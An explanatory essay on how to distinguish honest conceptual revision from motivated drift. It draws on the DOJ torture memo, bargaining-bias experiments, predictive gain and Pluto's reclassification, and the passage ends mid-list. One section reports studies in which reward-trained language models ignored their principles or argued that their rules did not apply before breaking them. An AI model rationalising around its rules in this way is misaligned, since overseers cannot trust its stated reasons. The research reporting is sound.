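# How to tell honest conceptual revision from motivated drift

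## Concepts, revision and four proposed tests

Conceptual revision is a change in what a term applies to, or in the rule for applying it, while people keep using the term. Zoologists revised "fish" when they stopped counting whales as fish, and there are many more examples in medicine, law and religion. Some revisions reflect a better understanding of the thing itself. Others are motivated drift, which happens because the new meaning benefits the reviser, whether or not the reviser is aware of it.

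The word "torture" is an example. A 1984 United Nations convention defines it, roughly, as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The United States is a party to that convention and has its own statute against torture. In 2002 the US Department of Justice read the word more narrowly, requiring pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or the lasting loss of an important bodily function. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, compares the two definitions. They give the same result for a prisoner who suffered organ failure, but could give opposite results for one who did not. The department's lawyers may well have believed their reading was correct, but it also benefited the government they served, whose interrogators could now do more without breaking the rule. What would show whether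 the reading was honest?

A dictionary would probably not settle whether waterboarding is torture. In *Conceptual Engineering*, Cappelen (2020) imagines an omniscient god announcing that "torture", as English speakers use it, does not cover waterboarding. Cappelen thinks it extremely unlikely that the argument would then stop. One explanation is that the parties are arguing about what the word should mean. This explanation fits the moral dispute better than the legal one, where what the signatories meant by the word also matters. But in both disputes, someone is proposing a meaning and needs to defend it.

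### Concept, definition and criterion

It helps to know exactly what a reviser has changed. Plunkett, in Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, loosely describes a concept as a constituent of thoughts. A definition states what falls under the concept, and a criterion is a rule people use in practice to decide whether the concept applies to something. People had the concept of gold long before they had chemistry. Scientists could later define gold by its spectral lines, and they now commonly define it by its atomic number, while a jeweller with a doubtful ring relies on a simple chemical test. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, remark that intuitively the concept has stayed the same through the change of definition. Revisers usually also offer a rationale, a stated reason why the revised concept is correct. A rationale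 is distinct from a criterion, because two people can accept the same rule for different reasons.

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. In *Conceptual Change*, Gouvêa and Brigandt survey historical work on concepts such as gene, species, acid and temperature, and point out that scholars can study how concepts change by tracing how scientists use them, without committing to a theory of their nature. The survey also shows that the sciences revise their concepts all the time, which makes it hard to regard a change of meaning as a fault in itself.

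Sometimes a revision is unavoidable because new facts leave it undecided whether an old term applies. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts define a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the term applies. Waismann imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed all the chemical tests for gold, yet emitted a new sort of radiation. He distinguished open texture from vagueness, which more accurate rules can fix. If "tall" is too vague for some purpose, people can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres, but they can't write such a rule in advance for a situation nobody has foreseen.

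*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises the objection that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate semantic points (cases that a word's meaning leaves open) from epistemic ones (cases where we merely do not know the answer). The gold example is open to this objection, because many philosophers would expect further science to reveal whether the strange substance was gold. The word "mother", an example that Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, is more secure. For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. Once medical technology allowed one woman to carry a child from another's ovum, investigation could not establish which was the real mother. Speakers can then decide the case one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Mechanical ventilators created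 a similar difficulty for "death", and doctors responded with neurological criteria.

So open texture can make a revision legitimate, and even necessary. It does not determine which revision to choose, and a person with an interest in the outcome may prefer one way of filling the gap for that reason alone. Not every reviser can appeal to open texture, either. "Severe" suffering was a vague notion in both 1984 and 2002, but the narrower reading of "torture" was not a response to the discovery of a new kind of pain.

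### Explication and the change of subject

Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of how to revise a concept well. In the procedure he called explication, one replaces a concept, at least in scientific or theoretical contexts, with a similar concept that is more useful there. *Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025) reproduces the four requirements that Carnap set for the new concept in 1950. First, it must be similar enough to the old concept to be usable in most of the same cases, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. Second, it must be exact, with explicit rules of use that connect it to a system of other scientific concepts. Third, it must be fruitful, which means that it helps to formulate many universal statements, such as empirical laws or logical theorems. Fourth, it must be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

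Carnap's example of the fish shows how the requirements trade off against each other. The word "fish" once covered animals that live in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists found that these animals have few other properties in common, whereas cold-blooded vertebrates with gills throughout life have many. Carnap thought the zoologists could have defined a wider concept that included whales just as exactly. (Österblom doubts this, since some animals live in the sea only part of the time.) The zoologists chose the narrower concept because it supported more general statements, and they accepted that it was less similar to the old one. Something similar happened with warmth. A person who enters the same room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold, may judge it warmer the second time although the thermometer shows no change. People have grown used to trusting the thermometer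 over the sensation.

These requirements are a good guide for someone who wants a concept that works better in science, but they are less help against someone with a different aim. Österblom, following the philosopher Peter Ludlow, distinguishes sharpening a term, which makes it less vague, from narrowing it, which restricts what it applies to. The Justice Department's reading of "torture" replaced "severe" with a more definite threshold, but it also excluded a large class of acts. A reviser can justify such a change by its exactness while benefiting from the narrowing. And if an improvement is always relative to some purpose, as Cappelen holds, one still has to ask whose purpose it is.

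P. F. Strawson, a British philosopher who worked on ordinary language, objected in 1963 that explication does not solve the problems it is meant to solve. People who are puzzled by an everyday concept want to understand that concept, and giving them a scientific one changes the subject. Strawson compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some, and that nobody blames a bacteriologist for using a microtome, a precision cutting instrument, instead. This reply works where the old concept causes the trouble. But as Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, has noticed, it does not quite answer Strawson's objection, because the bacteriologist, unlike the people Strawson describes, has no question about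 the tool being replaced.

Belleri states the objection more generally. Suppose a philosopher asks whether free will is compatible with determinism, using "free will" to mean the capacity to do otherwise. During the inquiry she comes to use the term to mean being the sole source of one's actions, and then answers yes. A critic can say she has answered a different question. The consequences are more serious with a rule, because someone who changes what a prohibition is about may appear to obey it while obeying a different one.

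A common reply is that a concept can keep its function while its extension, the set of things it applies to, changes. W. V. O. Quine suggested something similar in 1960, that we find out what makes an unclear expression worth troubling about and devise a substitute that serves the same function. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, applies the idea to "family". The word covers more kinds of household than it did some decades ago, but people still use it to keep track of how domestic life is organised, including how people raise children, form economic partnerships and pass on property. On this account, the concept has evolved rather than been replaced.

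Belleri is not convinced, partly because no individual speaker controls what function a concept acquires, so a philosopher who assigns it one may be mistaken. It is also hard to decide how finely to describe the function. The wider use of "family" preserves the concept's function if that function is described as keeping track of domestic life in general, but not if it is described as keeping track of married couples and their children. Similarly, both sides could agree that "torture" marks out treatment no official may inflict, and still disagree about every contested method of interrogation. The appeal to function therefore answers the claim that any change of extension changes the subject, but it gives little protection against a reviser who is also free to say what the function was. Belleri proposes that some inquiries may permit changes of meaning from the outset. Such changes would be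 much less objectionable, but people bound by a rule have not usually been given that permission.

### Persuasive definition and motivated reasoning

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a kind of revision that has more to do with attitudes than with theory. In a persuasive definition, a term he introduced in 1938, a familiar word's descriptive meaning changes but its emotional force stays the same. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from the French national research organisation CNRS, goes through one of his examples, in which two people discuss a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because of gaps in his education and literary knowledge. The other praises his imagination and originality, and concludes that he is a man of far deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker has changed what "culture" describes, and the friend receives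 the admiration that already went with the word. The word "torture" carries condemnation, which an act escapes if a new definition excludes it. Stevenson added that people may use such definitions consciously or unconsciously.

Some persuasive definitions are legitimate. Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, mentions Gandhi's definition of victory as one after which the defeated does not hate the victor, which hardly anyone would call deceptive. A criterion is therefore needed to separate legitimate cases from the rest. Keith Burgess-Jackson had proposed that a redefinition is acceptable if it only settles borderline cases and has an independent theoretical motivation. Aberdein objects that this risks circularity, since the reviser's own theory may have made the cases borderline. Aberdein instead asks revisers to state which theory their definition depends on and justify it to their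 audience. When an argument depends on the new sense, they should also explain why they attach it to the disputed word instead of coining a new one.

This is a sensible standard for conducting an argument, but a reviser could meet it in full and still have been drawn to the new meaning by what they gain from it. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants to reach, and Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the psychological evidence for it. On Kunda's account, people try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their search for support is biased because they look through memory for beliefs and rules that favour the conclusion, without realising that they would have found different ones if they had wanted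 a different conclusion. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity".

In one experiment Kunda describes, students who came to believe that introversion helps people succeed academically rated themselves as less extraverted than other students did. Most were extraverts to begin with, and they still rated themselves as extraverts. Motivation shifted their self-ratings, but prior knowledge limited the shift. People are also more likely to think themselves above average on traits that are open to several interpretations, apparently because they can define each trait by the qualities they have. This tendency weakened when experimenters asked them to use a specific definition.

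Psychologists had argued for years over whether a motive is needed to explain such results. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that a flattering conclusion may simply seem more plausible given what a person already believes. Kunda conceded that much of the evidence for a biased search was indirect, but some is more direct. People who had been led to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall introverted episodes from their own lives. Expecting to have to justify their conclusions makes people reason more carefully, but in Philip Tetlock's experiments this happened only if they knew before they saw the evidence. The people in such studies also had no preferred conclusion to begin with, so the results don't show whether that expectation removes the bias.

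A reviser's sincerity therefore doesn't show that the revision is honest. Someone who reasons in the way Kunda describes can deny in good faith that self-interest played any part, and can also give a respectable rationale. An honest reviser must not only believe the rationale but have been led to the new meaning by it, rather than by the prospect of gain.

### Honest revisers and good revisions

Whether a reviser was honest is a separate question from whether the revision is good. In an example from the CNRS entry, a teacher marks schoolwork by its content, while a parent whose son has spent the whole weekend on a history assignment maintains that good schoolwork is work in which the pupil is engaged and tries hard. The parent has plainly fitted the definition to the son, yet there is a reasonable educational case for counting effort. Conversely, a zoologist with nothing to gain might have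 kept whales among the fish out of respect for ordinary speech and ended up with a less fruitful concept. Evidence of a bad motive is a reason to examine a revision more closely, but it does not show that the revision is mistaken.

Defenders of the old meaning may have motives too. The CNRS entry criticizes Stevenson's story for making only the friend's admirer seem to be persuading anyone, although the critic uses the traditional definition of culture to exclude the friend just as the admirer uses the new one to include him.

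Four tests may help answer these questions. Independence from payoff is meant to assess the reviser's honesty, and predictive gain is meant to assess the quality of the revision. Disinterested agreement and the historical tests bear on both.

- Independence from payoff: would anyone have proposed the revision, and would others have accepted it, had nobody involved gained by it? The payoff is whatever the reviser, or those the reviser serves, gain if the new meaning wins acceptance.
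- Predictive gain: does knowing that something falls under the revised concept tell us more about it than the old concept did? To learn that an animal is a fish in the zoologist's sense, for instance, is to learn more about the rest of its anatomy than one learns from hearing that it lives in water.
- Disinterested agreement: do competent people with nothing at stake reach the same revision separately? They must work apart, so that their agreement does not come from one of them persuading the others.
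- Historical tests: is the revision continuous with the earlier use of the term, and how does it fare over time? To apply them one compares the new meaning with the record of past use, and then follows what happens to it after its adoption.

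## Independence from payoff, and experiments on self-serving interpretation

Independence from payoff is a counterfactual test of whether an interpretation would change if the evidence stayed the same but the reviser's potential gain were removed or reversed. If it would, something besides the evidence influenced the interpretation. Nobody can rerun a historical revision this way, but psychologists and economists have run such tests in the laboratory with words such as "fair" and "qualified", which people apply confidently without a precise rule.

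*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 study by the psychologists Messick and Sentis. They told people that one worker had spent seven hours on a task and received $25, and asked how much another worker should get for ten hours. The average answer was $35.24 when the person answering was the ten-hour worker, and $30.29 when the ten-hour worker was someone else. The hours and the first payment were the same in both versions, so the difference of $4.95 came from who would receive the money.

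There are at least two reasonable ideas of fair pay here. Paying both workers the same hourly rate would give the second about $35.71, and paying both the same sum would give $25. On average, people who had worked longer came very close to the hourly-rate amount, while the others ended up about halfway between the two amounts. These averages can't show how any one person reasoned, but each group could favour itself by giving more weight to an available principle, without inventing a new one.

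### The accident case

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer paired students as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a motorist for $100,000 over a collision. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had read them.

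The case leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), who later used the same file, report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that the car hit the motorcycle from behind at a junction with poor sight lines, and that no witness saw the moment of impact. The motorist admitted drinking earlier in the day, but witnesses disagreed about whether it had affected him. The motorcyclist may also have been careless in entering the junction, and under Texas law he would receive nothing if he was more at fault than the motorist. His claim for pain and suffering looked high given his medical records.

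Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the procedure. Before negotiating, each student wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. Each also guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned an extra dollar if the guess was within $5,000 of the award. The pair then had thirty minutes to settle, in six rounds. At the end of each round both made an offer, and if the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If they did not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. A pair that never agreed had to accept the judge's award of $30,560 as well as the fees. Every $10,000 was worth one real dollar, so a defendant who began with $10 and agreed to pay $40,000 went home with $6.

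The experimenters varied only the order of events. Some students learned their role before they read the testimony. Others read it and wrote down both figures before they learned which side they were on, so they had to decide what was fair without knowing which answer would benefit them. This is close to a pure counterfactual test, because both groups interpreted the same evidence but the second did so without knowing its payoff.

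McAdams (1998), in a review of experiments in law and economics, reports that 94% of pairs settled when students learned their roles after reading, but only 72% did when they learned them first. The two sides differed over what was fair, and over what the judge would award, only if they had known their roles while reading. McAdams also describes a 1993 experiment by the same four researchers in which everyone knew their role. The plaintiffs' idea of a fair settlement was on average $17,709 higher than the defendants', a gap of more than half what the judge awarded, and their prediction of the award was $14,527 higher.

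The students were probably not just naming figures as a bargaining tactic. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, points out that the experimenters had told them the other side would never see their answers. The students also had a small incentive, a dollar, to predict the award accurately. After the negotiation, they rated how much weight a judge would give to sixteen arguments, eight for each side, and here too the gap was larger among those who had known their roles from the start. So the role seems to have affected how they read the testimony, not just what they asked for at the end. Autor adds that after controlling for the difference in the two sides' perceptions, the order of events no longer seems to affect whether they settled.

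The point at which people learn their role may matter so much because it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Autor gives this as the researchers' hypothesis. It fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning as a biased search for support, because a student who has already weighed the arguments has less searching left to do.

Random assignment also matters because it prevents students from choosing a side based on what they already believe. Spamann (2024) cites evidence that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their own side. But lawyers have some choice about whom they work for, and someone who generally finds injured plaintiffs convincing may become a plaintiffs' lawyer for that reason.

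### How well the finding has held up

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when the participants knew their roles before studying the case, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis used the new data to compare the original effect with no effect, and shifted most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still regard their replication as successful. They attribute the statistical result to the effect being small in a controlled setting, and they found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the fall in settlements.

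This verdict on their own data is generous. The difference between 6% and 28% is weak evidence of how many lawsuits fail to settle because of self-serving bias. For conceptual revision, the relevant question is whether people with different payoffs read the same material differently. Settlement measures this only indirectly, and the more direct evidence is stronger. Spamann found that law students were substantially biased towards a randomly assigned side after spending forty minutes or less on the case. Stark and Milyavsky also found this bias among 468 students from twelve American law schools. Their participants were acting as the parties' lawyers, so the payoff belonged mainly to an imaginary client.

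Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to remove the bias. In a 1997 experiment, they gave the accident case to 98 business students and asked half of them, after reading it, to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. Among pairs who did this, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was $4,676, compared with $21,783 for the others. In the group's earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

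Listing weaknesses has been less successful since then. Spamann tried a simple intervention and the bias persisted. Stark and Milyavsky used nearly the same instructions as in 1997, which reduced the bias in predictions of the award but not in judgments of what was fair. A change to the fairness question may explain part of the difference, since they dropped the reference to a neutral third party and asked what would be fair regardless of the judge's award. They also mention an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which even an offer of 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not reduce partisan bias.

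Someone who predicts an award will find out whether the prediction was right, but no later event will settle what was fair. Revising a concept is usually more like judging fairness, because the dispute is about the standard itself. If Stark and Milyavsky are right, an honest effort to consider the other side helps least with judgments of this kind.

### Redefining merit, and fixing the criteria first

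The students in the accident case disagreed about how a loose standard applied to one set of facts. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, came closer to studying conceptual revision itself, because they measured changes in the standard. They asked people to assess applicants for jobs including police chief. In some versions the applicant had street experience but little formal education, and in others the reverse. The same description sometimes had a man's name and sometimes a woman's.

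The assessors tended to prefer a man for police chief. They saw him as having the same strengths as a woman with the same record, but they treated whatever strengths he had as more important to the job. They did not do the same for the woman's strengths. For a post in women's studies, where assessors preferred a woman, the criteria shifted in her favour. An assessor could therefore say truthfully that the better-qualified applicant had won, because the criteria had shifted to match that applicant's strengths.

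The assessors in this experiment gained little from the shift, because they were not going to work under the police chief and got only the result they preferred. The shift still had the structure of motivated drift, since the term stayed the same while the rule for applying it followed the favoured candidate. It would also be hard to detect in a single case, because a committee could have good reasons for ranking either education or street experience first. Only the comparison between versions of the experiment shows that the ranking depended on which candidate had which qualification.

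Uhlmann and Cohen then had some assessors commit to the hiring criteria before learning whether the applicant was a man or a woman. The preference for the man disappeared. This supports their view that the shift in criteria helped cause the discrimination, and was not just a justification people gave afterwards. It also suggests a practical rule for people revising a term, which is to settle what the term requires before finding out whom each answer would favour. The students who read the testimony before learning their roles in effect followed this rule.

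The rule works only on people who do not yet know which answer suits them, and a government lawyer asked to interpret "torture" knows that from the start. A committee that has already met the candidates can write its criteria before the vote and still write them to favor one of them. The rule also does not directly help with open texture, where nobody foresaw the case. People can still agree beforehand on what would make one way of filling the gap better than another. Zoologists who had agreed that a good concept of fish should support many general statements would have committed themselves to a standard before deciding whether whales were fish.

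### Opposite rewards in language models

An experimenter can assign people a role but has little control over what else they want. Two groups of researchers have run related experiments on language models, where training sets the payoff. "Payoff" is a loose term here, since the model gains nothing in the ordinary sense, but training makes it more likely to reach some conclusions than others, whatever the evidence.

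Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded one version of a model for recommending safe options and another for recommending risky ones. They then gave each version written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, both versions more often disregarded the principles and more often produced strained readings of them that seemed to permit the rewarded answer. The distortion followed the reward in both directions, so neither caution nor boldness explains it. Howe and Carroll used a second model to rate how strained the reasoning was. One of them also rated fifty examples by hand, and in 46 of them the human and model scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale.

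*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studied models that had learned a written set of rules and were then rewarded for breaking one of them. Before 92% of their rule-breaking answers, these models produced an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for a model that had received the same rewards without first learning the rules. Since the rewards were the same, the difference presumably comes from the rules. An argument that a case falls outside a rule is more useful to someone who has a rule to get round, so a careful rationale is not by itself a sign that the rationale came before the conclusion.

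### Applying the test outside the laboratory

People in real disputes are rarely assigned to their sides at random. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Such negotiations often depend on what comparable districts pay, and the researchers asked each side which districts it considered comparable. The two sides' answers differed in a self-serving way. Autor lists reasons for caution, including that the answers may have been strategic and that a third factor may explain the difference. A union might also have had good reasons for its list that have nothing to do with pay.

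The most direct way to approximate an experiment is to find people who had the same evidence but the opposite interest, and see whether they read it the same way. One can also check the dates. If someone made the proposal before there was anything to gain from it, the gain can't explain why it was made, although it might explain why it was later accepted. A third check is whether the revisers apply the new meaning when it works against their interests. For example, the US Department of Justice's narrow reading of "torture" depended on the payoff if the department would have rejected the same reading from a foreign government that was holding American prisoners.

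Asking the revisers again once the payoff has gone is a less reliable test than it looks. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who argues that a client should keep her firm on because she can help the client succeed, and who later has to report on whether the client is likely to stay in business. The arguments she made in the first role come more easily to mind in the second. Similarly, a lawyer who defended a reading for an employer may go on sincerely believing it in retirement, with nothing left to gain. To rule out the payoff's influence, the test has to use people who had nothing to gain when they first considered the evidence.

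The test applies both to the proposal of a revision and to its acceptance, and a revision can pass on one and fail on the other. Often only people with a stake in a definition question it, since the old meaning works well enough for everyone else. The proposal then depends on the payoff, but this shows little more than who had reason to examine the definition. Failing on acceptance is more serious, because if only those who benefit from a revision accept it, nobody has yet been persuaded by the rationale alone.

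### Drift without a payoff

A concept can shift without good reason even when nobody's interests are pushing it, as Levari and colleagues (2018) showed in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. They showed people a thousand dots, one after another, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, about half the dots were blue throughout. For the other group, blue dots gradually became rare, and people's concept of blue widened in response, so that they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

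The participants had nothing to gain from finding more blue dots. The change still occurred when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told them to be consistent and offered money for it, which gave participants a reason to keep the concept where it was. The researchers found the same pattern with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones.

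These experiments serve as a control for the others. Suppose a charity campaigns against a form of mistreatment, the mistreatment becomes less common, and the charity begins to apply the word to milder conduct. The charity may be protecting its income, but the people in the dot experiment also widened their concept, and they had no income to protect. To show motivated drift, a critic would need evidence that the charity's concept has widened more than that of observers who saw the same decline and had no stake in it.

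Independence from payoff also can't establish that a revision is an improvement. The wider concept of blue passes the payoff test easily, though nobody had learned anything new about the colour. But some changes of this kind are sensible. Levari and colleagues observe that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, whereas a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The two examples differ in the purpose of the concept, which the payoff test doesn't assess.

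### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its origin?

Some readers will object that the test commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail, and nobody thinks this counts against the structure. These readers will say that if a dream doesn't disqualify a hypothesis, self-interest shouldn't disqualify a definition.

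It shouldn't, and a small calculation shows what is right in the objection and what it leaves out. Suppose all we know about a proposed revision is that a certain person backs it. Before learning this, we thought the revision equally likely to be better than the old concept or no better. How far the person's support should change our minds depends on how much more likely they are to give it when the revision is better than when it isn't. This is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the initial odds by it gives the new odds. The figures below are invented for illustration.

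| Who backs the revision | Chance of backing it if it is better | Chance of backing it if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is better, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing at stake | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| Someone who gains from it | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | about 53% |

The disinterested person's support is good evidence because that person would probably have withheld it from a poor revision. The interested person would have backed the revision almost regardless of its quality, so their support is hardly evidence at all. But the result is still 53% and not, say, 20%, because the payoff only makes the proposal uninformative, not false. An interested person's support would count against a revision only if they were more likely to back worse revisions than better ones. This may sometimes happen, for example if a company pays for advocacy only where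 the case is too weak to succeed without it, but we would need separate evidence for it.

Someone who thought the backer was disinterested would have been 80% confident in the revision, and should drop to about 53% on learning of the payoff. The drop reflects only the loss of a point in the revision's favour, but it feels like discovering a point against it, which is how the fallacy arises.

By the same arithmetic, support from even a large number of interested people is weak evidence that a change is good. If they acted independently, it would take thirteen of them, each with a ratio of 1.12, to count for as much as one disinterested person. People who share a payoff are seldom independent, so the real number would be higher. Opposition from those who benefit from the old meaning is also weak evidence against a change, because they would resist nearly any change to it.

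Actions against a person's own interest can be much more informative. On these figures, someone who stands to gain from the revision declines to back it 5% of the time when it is better and 15% of the time when it is not, so their declining would lower the probability that it is better from 50% to 25%. Now suppose that someone who would lose by the revision backs it 40% of the time when it is better and 5% of the time when it is not. Their backing is 8 times as likely if the revision is better, so it raises the probability from 50% to 89%.

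All of this concerns how much weight to give the fact that somebody supports a revision, not the reasons they offer, which anyone can examine, as chemists did with benzene. But someone who stands to gain from a revision is likely to have selected their reasons, without intending to deceive anyone. Each reason may be sound while the ones against the revision are missing. The sensible response for a listener who knows about the payoff is to look for the missing reasons, much as the business students did when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

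## Predictive gain, and the 2006 definition of a planet

A revision can pass the payoff test, as the wider concept of blue in the dot experiment did, without adding to what people know. A revised concept has predictive gain if it lets us infer more about the things it covers than the old one did. Carnap's requirement that concepts be fruitful is similar, but predictive gain also applies to everyday words, and we can calculate it in simple cases.

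### Predicting new facts and protecting old claims

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos drew the underlying distinction for theories in 1970. Scientists seldom give up a good theory at the first observation that contradicts it. They change some other assumption, and Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as the change predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true. He called a research programme degenerating if its changes did nothing but protect the theory.

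Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and observers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but it turned out not to exist. Proposing Vulcan was still respectable, because astronomers could look for it and fail to find it. Someone who then declared Vulcan invisible would only have been protecting Newton's theory. A prediction that can fail is useful even when it does fail, because it gives critics something to check. One example is the failed prediction about how soon brain-dead bodies would stop functioning.

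Lakatos had earlier described the same manoeuvre with definitions. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is that the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", is to declare that the hollow cube was never a real polyhedron and tighten the definition to exclude it. This saves the formula, but nobody learns anything about solids. Mathematicians who instead asked why the hollow cube gives 4 found that the total depends on how a solid's surface is put together, and could then predict it for solids whose edges nobody had counted.

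The US Department of Justice's reading of "torture" resembles monster-barring. It would let officials keep saying that their interrogators did not torture, as long as the interrogators stayed below the new threshold, and it did not help anyone understand what a prisoner had been through.

### Measuring the gain

In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Davis (2021) argues that we should judge a category by the predictions it supports, not by how much someone likes it. If I tell you there is a dolphin in the water, you can infer that it has fins, a tail and many other features I haven't mentioned. Moving the boundary of "dolphin" changes what you can infer from the word, so it matters where people draw it.

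Davis measures this with expected squared error, the average of the squared difference between the best guess and the truth. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random. The best guess is 4.5, and the expected squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Both answers rule out four of the eight numbers, but learning the half reduces the error more because the four remaining numbers are closer together.

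The same measure works for probabilities. Suppose a town has 60 houses on a hill, each with a 1% chance of flooding in a given year, and 40 on a plain, each with a 21% chance. A buyer who can't tell them apart should give any house a 9% chance of flooding. If a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0, the expected squared error for a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.0819. A buyer who knows which houses are on the hill has an error of 0.0099 for those and 0.1659 for the others, and the average over all 100 houses is 0.0723. The gain of 0.0096 looks small because most of the error comes from chance, and knowing where a house stands doesn't help predict which year it will flood.

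Suppose a seller with 20 houses on the plain persuades the town to count them as "safe" along with the houses on the hill. The average risk is now 6% for the 80 "safe" houses and still 21% for the other 20, and the error rises to 0.0783. This removes 62.5% of the buyer's predictive gain from the original sorting.

| What the buyer knows | Expected squared error | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
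| Nothing about the houses | 0.0819 | none |
| Which are on the hill and which on the plain | 0.0723 | all |
| Which are "safe" in the seller's sense, and that the meaning has changed | 0.0783 | 37.5% |
| Which are "safe" in the seller's sense, but not that the meaning has changed | 0.0803 | about 17% |

The seller's category is still better than no category, since the seller could truthfully advertise that "safe" houses flood less than a third as often as the rest. The test therefore has to compare a revised concept with the old one rather than with no concept at all. In the last row, the buyer still expects a "safe" house to have a 1% chance of flooding, and most of the remaining gain disappears.

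Those two rows also bear on an objection to Davis, who claims that adopting a category that misclassifies some share of cases is functionally the same as reserving the right to lie about that share. One reader replied that a speaker who is open about the new boundary deceives no one, since listeners can adjust. Adjusting helps, but a buyer who knows about the change still has less than half the gain, because the buyer can no longer tell which "safe" houses are on the plain.

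In Davis's example, a factory engineer programs a machine to sort blue, egg-shaped objects called "bleggs", which contain the metal vanadium, from objects called "rubes", which do not. Natural categories reduce the expected squared error about an object's colour, shape and vanadium content from 13.63 to 1.38. A boundary that also counts some rube-like objects as bleggs reduces it only to 4.12. But the engineer part-owns the supplier, which receives two dollars for every object labelled a blegg and one for every object labelled a rube. If the engineer scores the categories by error minus the supplier's revenue, where lower is better, the distorted boundary scores better.

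Good categories still depend on what people value, because our values determine which predictions matter. The facts then determine which boundary best serves those predictions. As Davis points out, a chemist with no interest in human beings would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock, and we call both poison because we care about staying alive. But once we have decided to predict harm to people, biochemistry determines which substances belong in the group.

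### Eris and the vote in Prague

Pluto had been the ninth planet since 1930. In 1992 astronomers began to find other icy bodies beyond Neptune, in a region called the Kuiper Belt, and in July 2005 a team led by Mike Brown of the California Institute of Technology announced one, now called Eris, that is more massive than Pluto. Soter (2006) argued in *What is a Planet?* that if Pluto was a planet, there was no physical reason to exclude Eris, dozens of other large round bodies in the belt, or Ceres, the largest asteroid.

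The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which approves the names of objects in the sky, had a procedure for naming small bodies but none for planets, so its leaders thought they had to classify Eris before anyone could name it. *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021) describes what followed. The paper is severely critical of the outcome, but its account relies heavily on what Ron Ekers, the union's president at the time, has said since. A committee prepared a definition that required a planet to orbit a star and be massive enough for gravity to make it round. The leadership kept the definition secret until the union's General Assembly had opened in Prague in August 2006, although the union's rules required months of notice. Ekers has since accepted that this may have been a mistake. Specialists in orbital dynamics were angry that the proposal did not also require a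 planet to have cleared other bodies from its orbit. In about four days, a group of them drafted an alternative, which the assembly adopted on 24 August.

Under the definition, a planet in our solar system is a body that

- orbits the Sun,
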